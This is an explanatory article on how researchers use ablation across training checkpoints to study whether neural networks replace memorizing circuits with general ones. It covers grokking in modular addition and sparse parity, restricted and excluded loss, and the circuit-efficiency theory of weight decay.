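# What ablation across training checkpoints shows about the shift from memorized heuristics to general circuits

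## What ablation measures and why it is repeated during training

Ablation means disabling part of a neural network and measuring how much worse the network then does at a task. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Most ablation studies use one finished network, but some repeat the same ablations on checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved at intervals during training, to see whether the same parts matter early in training and at the end.

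Ablation is repeated during training because a network can reach the right answers by storing them, applying shallow rules that usually work, or computing the rule that generated them. Networks often begin with storage and shallow rules and generalize later, sometimes long after their accuracy on the training data has stopped changing. An accuracy curve shows when that happens but very little about how. The early mechanisms might disappear, the later ones might depend on them, or they might stay in place while training adds more.

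### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer represents each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the position where the model predicts the next word. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer then processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed pattern back into it, scaled by that number.

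The adding is what makes ablation practicable. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, and leaving aside some normalization steps, the stream after layer L is just a sum:

stream = input embedding + (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers 1 to L

A researcher can remove one term from the sum and run the rest of the model as usual. Later layers then compute from an altered stream, so the measured damage includes effects on any downstream computation that depended on the missing term.

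A component is any part of a model that a researcher can switch off on its own, and a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a behaviour. The size of the components matters because two behaviours in the same network can share heads but not neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the same models, into heads and whole MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 components) and into neurons (229,376 or more). With heads and MLP blocks, a median 88.6% of the components in the circuit for one example of a task came from a common set that recurred across examples. But ablating one task's circuit hurt an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. With neurons, the damage was far more specific to the task, but median recurrence was 3.9%.

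### Memorized answers, heuristics and general circuits

When a network learns addition from a sample of all possible sums, a memorizing circuit reproduces the answers in the sample and fails on other sums, while a general circuit performs the addition. Heuristics fall between the two. They are shallow rules that give right answers on many inputs and wrong answers on others, and the border between them and memorization is blurry. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a small transformer on addition and found that it beat chance on unseen sums well before it generalized. Its accuracy on those sums matched the share of them that appeared in the training data with the two numbers swapped. The network had apparently learned that order doesn't matter, and otherwise relied on memorized answers. On division, where order does matter, its accuracy on unseen problems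 stayed near zero until it generalized.

Heuristics in language tasks are messier. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another can do well by answering yes whenever the two share most of their words. This rule wrongly answers yes for "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". Researchers therefore report both in-domain accuracy, on inputs like the training data, and out-of-domain accuracy, on inputs designed to make the heuristics fail.

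The shift is most dramatic in grokking, a delayed rise in accuracy on unseen inputs long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers learning algorithmic tasks. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a modular addition network that reached 100% accuracy on its training sums early but approached 100% on unseen sums only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

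### How to switch a part off

The crudest method is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value. If a head normally outputs something close to 5, later layers may depend on that baseline, and changing it to zero then disrupts computations that never used the head's information. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy, suspected this was why, and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies from input to input and keeps the constant part.

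The result then depends on which inputs go into the average. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, finishes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John handing a drink to somebody, where the right next word is "Mary". One name occurs twice in every such sentence. Averaging over these sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which the model needs, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

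The ablation method also affects how large a circuit appears. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared both methods and found zero ablation so aggressive that the remaining model had to keep more components to perform well. Comparisons between checkpoints are therefore meaningful only if they use the same ablation method.

Pruning instead searches for the smallest set of components that can do the task alone, called a subnetwork. Testing every combination is infeasible, since GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and so 2^144 possible sets of heads. Researchers usually learn a mask instead. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) gave each head and each MLP layer a switch that could take any value between 0 (replace the output with its mean) and 1 (leave it unchanged). They froze the network's weights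 and adjusted only the switches by gradient descent, rewarding agreement with the full network's predictions and penalizing switches left on. They then rounded every switch to 0 or 1.

### Necessary and sufficient

Ablating a set of components S asks whether S is necessary. Ablating everything except S asks whether S is sufficient. Barez and colleagues write the two as scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated ÷ performance of the full network)

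sufficiency = performance with everything except S ablated ÷ performance of the full network

A necessity score needs a control, because removing any large part of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks, and count only the extra damage from removing the circuit.

The two tests can give very different circuit sizes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the concept of animacy, ablated connections between components, starting with the most important. Removing 20 connections brought a measure of how much of the behaviour survived below 0.1 in all four models, although the circuits sufficient for the task were often large. The two results are compatible, as an invented example shows.

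### A worked example

Suppose a network chooses whichever of two answers scores higher. The right answer scores 10 and the wrong answer scores 6.5. Here are three ways the network might produce the 10.

In the first design, ten independent rules each add 1 to the score. Losing one rule leaves 9 and losing three leaves 7, which are both still enough to win, but losing four leaves 6, and the rival wins. In the second, a chain of two steps produces the whole 10, and the second step uses the first step's output, so losing either step or both reduces the score to 0. In the third, two backups can each supply the full 10 alone, so the score stays at 10 if one is lost and falls to 0 only if both are.

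| Design | Score lost with one part | Score lost with two parts | Two single losses added up | Fewest removals that flip the answer | Fewest parts that keep it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent rules | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Two-step chain | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Pair of backups | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Damage is additive when the loss from removing several components together equals the sum of their individual losses, as with the rules. It is subadditive when the joint loss is smaller than that sum, as with the chain, and superadditive when it is larger, as with the backups. One backup scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency, while one step of the chain scores 1 for necessity and 0 for sufficiency.

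Superadditive damage points towards redundancy rather than a shared mechanism. The chain in the example could serve a thousand different kinds of input, and the damage from removing its parts would still be subadditive. The evidence that a mechanism is shared is that a single removal hurts performance on many kinds of input at once.

Superadditive damage can also come from a threshold alone. The effects of removing the ten rules add up exactly when measured by score. But removing any one of four rules leaves the answer correct, while removing all four makes it wrong, so the damage looks superadditive when measured by accuracy, even though the rules don't interact. Accuracy also has a floor. Once a network gets everything wrong, further removals can't lower its accuracy, and the joint damage may look subadditive for that reason alone. Most published results are reported as accuracy, so this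 ambiguity applies to them.

All three designs have counterparts in real models. Wang and colleagues found backups in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and so favors spare capacity. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, later sorted the connections in the same model into "ADDER", "AND" and "OR" gates, which correspond to the rules, the chain and the backups respectively. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's output shifted. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, but a much larger effect for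 ADDER gates. Removing one connection from an OR gate had very little effect, but this is weaker evidence because they had identified OR gates largely by the weak effect of single removals.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes a circuit with the shape of the chain, found in small models trained on Python code with most weights forced to zero. To close a quotation, two neurons in an early MLP detect the opening quote mark and its type, and an attention head ten layers later copies the type to the end of the string. Across their tasks, circuits like this one passed both tests. The model still performed when Gao and colleagues mean-ablated everything else, and failed badly when they ablated only the circuit. But they caution that mean ablation is an imperfect check on whether a circuit reflects what the model actually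 does.

### Effective size

The last column of the table gives the effective size, which is the size of the smallest subnetwork that matches the full network on a stated dataset. In an early version of this measure, Merrill and colleagues removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and counted how many had to stay to keep every prediction the same. Bhaskar and colleagues use learned masks and accept a subnetwork whose accuracy is within 3% of the full network's, testing sizes in steps of 5% of the components. The dataset must be stated because effective size depends on it. A few heuristics may be enough to match the full network on in-domain data but fail on harder data, so the same checkpoint can have a small effective size on the first and a large one on the second.

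Every published effective size is an upper limit, because the pruning may have missed a smaller circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a toy circuit of three components that breaks if any one is removed but still works if a particular pair is removed, as would happen if the two cancelled each other. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at three components, even though one is enough.

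When a network has backup components, a pruned circuit needs only one of them. Chen and colleagues point out that with learned masks, which one survives depends on the mask's random starting values. Two checkpoints could therefore yield quite different subnetworks even if the network has not changed. Low overlap between the subnetworks is weak evidence of change unless several pruning runs agree.

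### Three accounts and their predictions

In the replacement account, training builds a general circuit whose components are largely separate from those of the memorizing circuit, and the memorizing circuit fades once the general one can perform the task. This is the standard interpretation of grokking, which Merrill and colleagues describe as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one.

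In the building-on account, the network first learns components that compute shallow features, then learns others that use those features to compute something more general. Bhaskar and colleagues call the attention heads learned first a "heuristic core".

According to the accumulation account, training keeps adding heuristics, each correct on its own range of inputs, and the early ones stay in use. On this account, the model has no general circuit and only appears to have a general ability because its many heuristics together cover a wide range of inputs.

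Bhaskar and colleagues stated two of the predictions for replacement, that the subnetworks are separate and that effective size shrinks. The other entries in the table follow from the accounts as stated.

| Account | Effective size on unseen or out-of-domain inputs, as the network generalizes | Overlap between early and late components | Damage from removing the early components late in training |
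|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Falls | Low | Little or none on new inputs |
| Building-on | Rises | High: the late circuit contains the early components | Severe and broad: general behaviour fails too |
| Accumulation | Rises | High: early heuristics remain among the later ones | Partial: limited to the inputs and the share of the score those heuristics supply |

Effective size and overlap distinguish replacement from building-on and accumulation, but they don't distinguish those two from each other. Building-on and accumulation differ only in the last column, in the same way as the chain and the ten rules. If general behaviour depends on early components, removing them should destroy it, and removing the later components as well should lower the score little further. If heuristics accumulate independently, removing the early ones should lower the score only by their own share.

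Thresholds and backups are also most misleading in the last column. In the invented network, removing four of the ten early rules flips the answer, which looks the same in accuracy as the collapse of a chain. An early component with a backup can also seem obsolete while it still works fully, so harmless removal doesn't prove that the component has been replaced. A convincing test requires removing early components in combination as well as singly, and reporting scores alongside accuracy.

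The accounts also leave open what happens after general behaviour appears. Late training might merge many heuristics into fewer mechanisms that each serve many inputs, which is called consolidation here. This could follow either building-on or accumulation. Effective size would then rise and later fall, while a single removal would come to cause damage on more kinds of input. The fall alone would not be enough to show consolidation, since replacement also predicts it.

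## The view that a general circuit replaces a memorizing one

The best evidence for replacement comes from small networks that learn tasks with one exact rule, such as addition. On these tasks, researchers can work out what the general circuit computes, remove it from each checkpoint, and see whether something else was producing the answers earlier in training. Nanda et al. and Merrill et al. both did this in 2023, and later work still cites their studies for the replacement account. For example, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) summarizes Nanda et al. as finding that general circuits "replace memorization lookup tables".

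### How a small transformer adds

Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 50 and 80, the answer is 17. They trained the networks on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible ordered pairs, about 3,800, and tested them on the rest. The network they analyze most closely has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights.

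The finished network adds by rotation. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced around a clock face, so that adding 80 means moving the hand on by 80 steps. A hand that passes 112 starts again from 0, which takes care of the remainder. The network uses several of these clocks at once, and they differ in how far one step turns the hand. On the clock with frequency k, one step is k/113 of a full circle, an angle of w = 2πk/113. To add a and b, the network does the following on each clock:

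1. The embedding converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of the hand, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these coordinates to get the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights turn the hand back by c steps for every candidate answer c, and add up the results from all the clocks:

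score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the frequencies k

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, but on a single clock some wrong answers score almost as high. On the clock with frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14/113 come to 112/113 of a circle. On the clock with frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network uses five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

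Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm with the Fourier transform, which rewrites any table of numbers as a sum of waves. The embedding had sizeable weights at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. A sum of the five cosines, with fitted weights, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Every other network they trained with weight decay that generalized correctly used some version of the same algorithm, though the frequencies varied between networks.

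### Removing frequencies from the finished network

They then checked the algorithm by ablating frequencies in the network's output, whereas most studies would ablate a head or a neuron. They wrote the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves, deleted some of the waves, and recomputed the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. The loss is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Deleting any one of the key frequencies increased the loss significantly, and deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so what remained outside the general circuit was slightly harmful.

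An ablation inside the network gave the same result. The output weights read the MLP's activity along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them increased it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. In four more networks with different random starting weights, deleting the key frequencies from the output raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting everything else lowered it.

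These checks lacked a control using randomly chosen frequencies, which *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) later supplied. The paper compares keeping or removing the strongest frequencies in networks that add modulo 31 with keeping or removing the same number of random ones. These networks also relied on a small set of strong frequencies, though one that learned under a different training rule depended on a larger set.

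On other tasks, even closely related ones, the few essential frequencies are less clearly separated from those the network can do without. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes the same test on modular subtraction. Keeping only the key frequencies left a loss of about 0.7, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁸ for addition, because the subtraction network also depended on several other frequencies. A measure that keeps only the key frequencies would therefore understate how well that network's general circuit works.

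### Restricted and excluded loss

The finished network contains almost nothing but the general circuit. This is what we would expect if the general circuit replaced the memorizing one, but it could also happen if the general circuit built on the memorizing one and absorbed everything useful. To find out what happened earlier in training, Nanda and colleagues turned the two ablations into measures they could compute at every checkpoint.

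Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies and a constant term. It measures how well the general circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss after deleting only the key frequencies, and it measures how well the network does without the general circuit. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs because a memorizing circuit doesn't improve predictions on any others.

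They expected memorization to survive the second ablation, which deletes the key frequencies. A stored list of answers to 3,800 arbitrary pairs has no periodic pattern, so writing it as a sum of waves takes a small amount of nearly every wave. The key frequencies account for at most 40 of the 12,769 waves, so deleting them should barely change the stored answers, but it removes the general circuit altogether.

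Training then divided into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls along with the training loss |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the network learned its training pairs just as well with the key frequencies deleted, which supports the assumption that memorization is spread across the waves. The middle phase matters most for the replacement account, because the network came to produce the same training answers in a different way. Over 8,000 epochs, those answers came to depend on five frequencies that the network hadn't needed before, while the ordinary loss curves stayed flat, low on training pairs and high on unseen ones.

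The ablations also explain why accuracy on unseen pairs lagged so far behind. As an invented example, suppose that at some checkpoint in the middle phase, the general circuit adds 4 points to the right answer for every pair. The memorizing circuit adds 6 points to the right answer for a training pair, but for an unseen pair it adds up to 5 points to wrong answers more or less at random. The network then gets training pairs right, by 10 points to 0, but often gets unseen pairs wrong, by 5 to 4. Deleting everything but the key frequencies removes the memorizing circuit's contribution, so the network gets unseen pairs right as well. Nanda and colleagues found this pattern in their network, where keeping only the key frequencies improved accuracy during training. The general circuit had formed before training removed the noise that hid its effect.

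This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the general circuit builds on the memorizing one, at least for this network. If general behaviour had depended on the memorizing circuit's outputs, deleting them should have made that behaviour worse.

During the cleanup phase, the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and the remaining weights became much more concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which favors the general circuit because that circuit can reach low loss with smaller weights.

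The four other networks went through the same three phases. All of them finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Without weight decay, the network memorized its training pairs but never generalized, and its excluded loss did not rise, which shows that a long training run is not enough to produce the rise. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends both measures to networks that learn other group operations, such as combining two permutations into one, and finds the same three phases.

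Deleting a wave from the output can show that one computation took over from another in the output, but not which heads and neurons produced the wave. Both computations could have used the same heads and neurons, whereas replacement, as usually described, requires largely separate ones.

### Two sets of neurons in sparse parity

Merrill and colleagues provided evidence about neurons on a different task, sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The three positions are always the same, but the network has to learn them. The researchers trained a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples, and repeated the experiment five times with different examples and starting weights. The networks grokked, and their accuracy on new inputs jumped from chance to 100%.

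At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the network's effective size by removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. The remaining subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude as accuracy on new inputs jumped. It ended with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two.

Merrill and colleagues suspect from these sizes that their networks use one of two designs. Three values of +1 or −1 can occur in 2³ = 8 combinations, so a network can solve the task with one neuron for each combination. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a network that needs only six neurons. A solution with four neurons exists, but none of the runs produced it. A fall in effective size is expected if a general circuit replaces a memorizing one, though Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite trend in a language model.

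They next tracked the incoming weights of three groups of neurons across training: those in the final subnetwork, all the remaining neurons, and a random set the same size as the final subnetwork. Until shortly before the transition, the average size of these weights was about the same in all three groups. Then the weights of the six or eight neurons in the final subnetwork grew rapidly, while the other neurons' weights slowly decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorization grew a little at first and then died out.

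Finally, they ran each group alone at each checkpoint and counted how often its predictions matched those of the full network on 100 test inputs. At the transition, the final subnetwork came to match the full network completely, while the remaining neurons matched it less often. Before the transition, the subnetwork's six or eight neurons were largely inactive, and the rest of the layer produced the predictions, which were no better than guesses on new inputs. The results were similar with weaker weight decay and with four relevant positions instead of three.

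This is the clearest evidence for separate components, since it shows one group of neurons losing control of the output as another gains it. But the example is very small. The network has only one hidden layer, and no neuron in that layer receives another's output, so it was almost impossible for later components to build on earlier ones as they can in a deeper network. The fact that they didn't is little evidence about whether they do in deeper networks.

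Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found the same division of neurons in modular addition. The weights of most neurons shrank to zero while a few neurons grew, each dominated by one frequency. The researchers also gave 10% of the training pairs random labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing them. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005, the network generalized and forgot the random labels, but with 0.0001 it generalized almost perfectly and kept them. A general circuit can therefore form without replacing what the network has memorized, and in this experiment replacement required strong enough weight decay.

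### How much of the early network is memorization?

The account is only roughly right to call the early circuit a memorizing one. Merrill and colleagues conclude that their addition network was "not exactly memorizing" early on, because it could already answer swapped sums before it grokked. The general circuit therefore took over partly from a heuristic, that a + b equals b + a, which is true of every sum. The general algorithm also treats the two orders alike, so the network may have discarded the heuristic and computed the same property another way, or it may have kept the parts that computed it. An accuracy curve can't distinguish these possibilities, and Merrill and colleagues ran their neuron ablations only on parity.

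*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect, but there it results from the network's architecture. The network, which has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and adds modulo 23, first sums the representations of the two numbers. Its output is therefore the same for a + b and b + a, so once it has memorized one, it gets the other right without further learning. It was trained on 75% of the pairs, so most unseen pairs had a swapped partner in the training data. At the end of memorization, it was right on about 70% of unseen pairs and failed on all those whose swapped partner was also missing from the training data. A transformer receives the numbers in order, so swapping them changes its input, and it has to learn to get swapped pairs right.

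Their network first memorized the training pairs whose swapped partners were also in the training data, in effect starting with the answers that appeared twice as often. It had mastered these pairs by about step 1,000. By then its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero, below where it started, and it memorized those only afterwards.

He et al. divide the rest of training into two stages of generalization. In the first, the training loss is still falling and the weights keep growing, while weight decay removes all but the strongest frequency from each neuron. The loss on unseen pairs drops sharply. In the second, which starts around step 10,000, the training loss is close to zero, so weight decay is almost the only force still acting on the weights. The weights shrink, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises slowly to 100%.

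The late part of this sequence resembles the cleanup phase, but the early part differs. In the network of Nanda et al., the final frequencies were unused during memorization. He et al., by contrast, found that many neurons already had a dominant frequency when memorization ended, around step 2,200, with noise at the other frequencies. They tracked weights without ablating anything, and describe the memorizing network as a "perturbed Fourier solution". On this description, the general circuit is what remains of the memorizing one after weight decay removes the noise, which is closer to refinement than replacement.

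The two networks differ in design and in the size of the task, but the amount of training data may matter more. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers generalized immediately, with no separate memorizing phase, when trained on 60% or more of the pairs. He and colleagues used 75%. With that much data, the correct rule probably influences the weights from early on, even in a network that still shows a delay. One circuit may cleanly replace another only when data is scarcer, as in the 30% experiments.

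### Choosing the key frequencies in hindsight

A more basic objection to restricted and excluded loss is that Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by inspecting the finished network, then looked for the same frequencies in earlier checkpoints. This guarantees that the measures will detect the final circuit, but any other periodic circuit that the network used temporarily would count as memorization.

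A network halfway through training could be relying on a frequency that later disappears, and excluded loss would miss it. Networks start with many more frequencies than they keep. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) studied networks that learn modular addition from randomly initialized embeddings, which contain all the frequencies at roughly similar strengths. Only three to five survived training. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived (a correlation of 0.85), but the strongest frequencies did not always survive. A trained network couldn't add with only one of its surviving frequencies. Its loss was still considerable with two and close to zero with three.

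As a partial answer, Nanda and colleagues also deleted each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn at each checkpoint and recorded the largest resulting loss on the training data. This doesn't require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and they report that the curves looked broadly similar. But they still had to assume that the general circuit uses frequencies, which they knew only from analyzing the finished network.

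*Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, 2026) tests this view more directly. Yang trained 12 two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47, each paired with a control that had the same starting weights but too little data to generalize. Yang compared two checkpoints of each network, the last that had memorized without generalizing and the first that generalized reliably, and measured what each part contributed by ablating the parts in every possible combination. Between these checkpoints, the contribution of the five strongest frequencies through the first attention layer to predictions on unseen pairs grew by 0.52 bits per pair more than in the controls. (One extra bit roughly doubles the probability the network assigns to the right answer.) When Yang chose the five frequencies using only the memorizing checkpoint, the figure was 0.50.

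So hindsight made very little difference to the result. Removing the same frequencies also did more damage after the transition than before it, by 1.1 bits on training pairs and 2.8 on unseen ones, consistent with the rise in excluded loss.

Yet the same test weakens the idea of a clean replacement. If a researcher can pick out the important frequencies from the memorizing checkpoint, then the beginnings of the general circuit were already in the memorizing network, much as He and colleagues found. Even frequencies chosen from the controls, which never generalized, showed a positive gain. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' finding that the starting weights strongly influence which frequencies the network ends up using. Yang also found that the embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs all contributed more to unseen pairs after the transition, and that the task did not shift from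 one component to another. Yang concludes that grokking recodes an existing circuit.

Although the five frequencies were chosen with hindsight, ablating them at epoch 1,400 shows that the training answers didn't depend on them at that point. The same ablation at epoch 9,400 shows that the answers depended on them by then. The earlier ablation doesn't show what the training answers depended on instead. In these studies, the memorizing circuit is whatever remains after removing the general one, which is all the other waves in the output or, in the parity network, the other 990 or so neurons. None of the researchers identified its parts or showed how it stores an answer. It could combine a lookup table, a heuristic about swapped pairs and several abandoned frequencies, and its fading would look the same.

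No one could have used these measures to predict the transition during training. Before the transition, the parity network's final neurons could not be told apart from a random set by the size of their weights, and the addition network's key frequencies were known only at the end. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is similarly retrospective. They also point out that grokking experiments differ from language model pretraining in dataset size, weight decay strength and number of passes through the data, and that no study has yet shown that the quantitative results apply to such pretraining.

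## Why training would favour the general circuit, and when it does not

Nanda and colleagues suggested that weight decay favours the general circuit because that circuit needs smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a theory that predicts when the general circuit should take over and when it should not.

### Efficiency and the penalty on weights

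With weight decay, training minimizes a sum of two terms:

loss = error on the training data + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the decay. Once every training answer is right, scaling up all the scores by the same factor makes the network more confident and lowers the error further. Larger scores usually require larger weights, which the second term penalizes, so training settles where the two pressures balance.

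Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm. To compare circuits, they borrow a rule from plain multilayer networks: multiplying every weight in a network of κ layers by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit with output strength w then has the norm

norm = w^(1/κ) × P

where P is its norm at strength 1. Suppose a three-layer network needs an output strength of 8, and P is 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorizing one. The cube root of 8 is 2, so the norms are 2 and 4. The penalties, half the squared norms, are 2 and 8 before multiplying by α. Both circuits fit the training data equally well, but one costs four times as much.

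This doesn't yet explain the delay. Varma and colleagues name three conditions that together produce grokking: one circuit generalizes while another only memorizes, the general circuit is more efficient, and the general circuit is slower to learn. They checked this in a simulation using two lookup tables with learned output strengths. With all three conditions in place, the loss on unseen inputs fell late. When they made the general table less efficient, its output strength never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the loss on unseen inputs fell along with the training loss. The simulation shows that the conditions are sufficient, but its circuits are fixed tables, which real networks don't contain.

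The same rule determines whether any of the memorizing circuit survives. In the three-layer example, the general circuit alone has a weight-decay penalty of 2. Shifting one unit of strength to the memorizing circuit removes less than 0.2 from the penalty and adds 2, so the network with the lowest penalty has no memorizing circuit. With κ = 1, the general circuit alone has a penalty of 32, but giving it 6.4 units of strength and the memorizing circuit 1.6 lowers the total to 25.6. Varma and colleagues prove that, when circuits give identical scores on the training data, the most efficient circuit takes all the strength if κ is 2 or more, and every circuit keeps some if κ is below 2.

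A leftover share would be easy to miss in an ablation. If a researcher removed the general circuit from the κ = 1 network, the remaining strength of 1.6 could still put the right answer first on every training example. Training accuracy would then stay the same, even though the score had fallen by 80%.

### The critical dataset size

Why should the general circuit be the cheaper one? If a circuit already answers a new training example correctly, it can stay as it is. A general circuit does this for every new example, so its P doesn't depend on the number of examples, D. A memorizing circuit has to store nearly every addition, so its P grows with D. With only a handful of examples, memorizing is probably cheaper. The critical dataset size is the point where the two costs meet:

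P of the memorizing circuit at D = P of the general circuit

Since α multiplies both penalties, it cancels out. Stronger weight decay may speed up grokking, but it shouldn't move the critical size.

Varma and colleagues tested the assumption about the norm each circuit needs in one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. They trained on random labels to get networks that only memorize, and on large datasets to get networks that almost only generalize. To reach a given score, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while the general networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. However, the norm needed varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than the general ones.

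### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory implies that a network should lose its general circuit if its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the missing pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop was sharp and happened at the same subset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay. Many of the nine other tasks they tried showed similar drops.

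Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits might coexist, in which case accuracy on unseen pairs would rise late and only partway, a result called semi-grokking. The theory allows this but does not require it. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended in semi-grokking, including one with 83% accuracy on unseen pairs. Other runs only paused at partial accuracy. One stayed near 55% for ten million epochs, then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient general circuit.

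Replacement can therefore be partial, and it can be reversed. Varma and colleagues estimated the balance between the general circuit and memorization with a method close to the frequency ablations of Nanda and colleagues. They separated the part of the scores that follows the addition algorithm, at any frequency, and counted the rest as memorization. In networks that had continued training on smaller datasets, the ratio between the two parts changed smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. The method probably overstates the general circuit, because both circuits raise the score of the right answer on training pairs, which makes them hard to separate there. Even so, checkpoints from a run on one dataset show the balance for that dataset only, and the same architecture could end up with a very different balance on another.

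The critical size also depends on the network's training history. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy on unseen pairs with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already generalized still had about 70% accuracy after further training on only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

### Larger networks and larger datasets

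Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained networks of different sizes on the same addition task. A transformer with a residual stream 64 numbers wide generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while a transformer half that width needed 4,000. Larger networks could also memorize more examples. A network therefore groks when its dataset is above the critical size but still small enough to memorize.

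If the dataset is too large to memorize, the general circuit forms because it directly lowers the training error, so it does not depend on weight decay. The weight norm typically rises instead of falling. Huang and colleagues trained a network with a stream only 8 wide on 3,000 examples. In some runs it memorized part of the data, stalled, and then improved on training and unseen pairs together, which they call progression.

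These regimes also explain why, with scarce data, a mid-sized network can generalize worse than both a smaller and a larger one. The small network can't memorize all the training examples, the mid-sized one does, and the large one needs fewer examples before the general circuit becomes more efficient than memorization.

### Is it the norm or the structure?

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, argue that the important change is in which connections the network uses, rather than in the size of its weights. They trained networks on addition modulo 67 until the networks generalized, kept the largest 40% of the weights, reset these to their starting values and trained again. These subnetworks generalized almost as soon as they had fitted the training data. Full networks scaled down to the same starting weight norm took much longer, and so did equally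 sparse networks whose connections were chosen by other methods.

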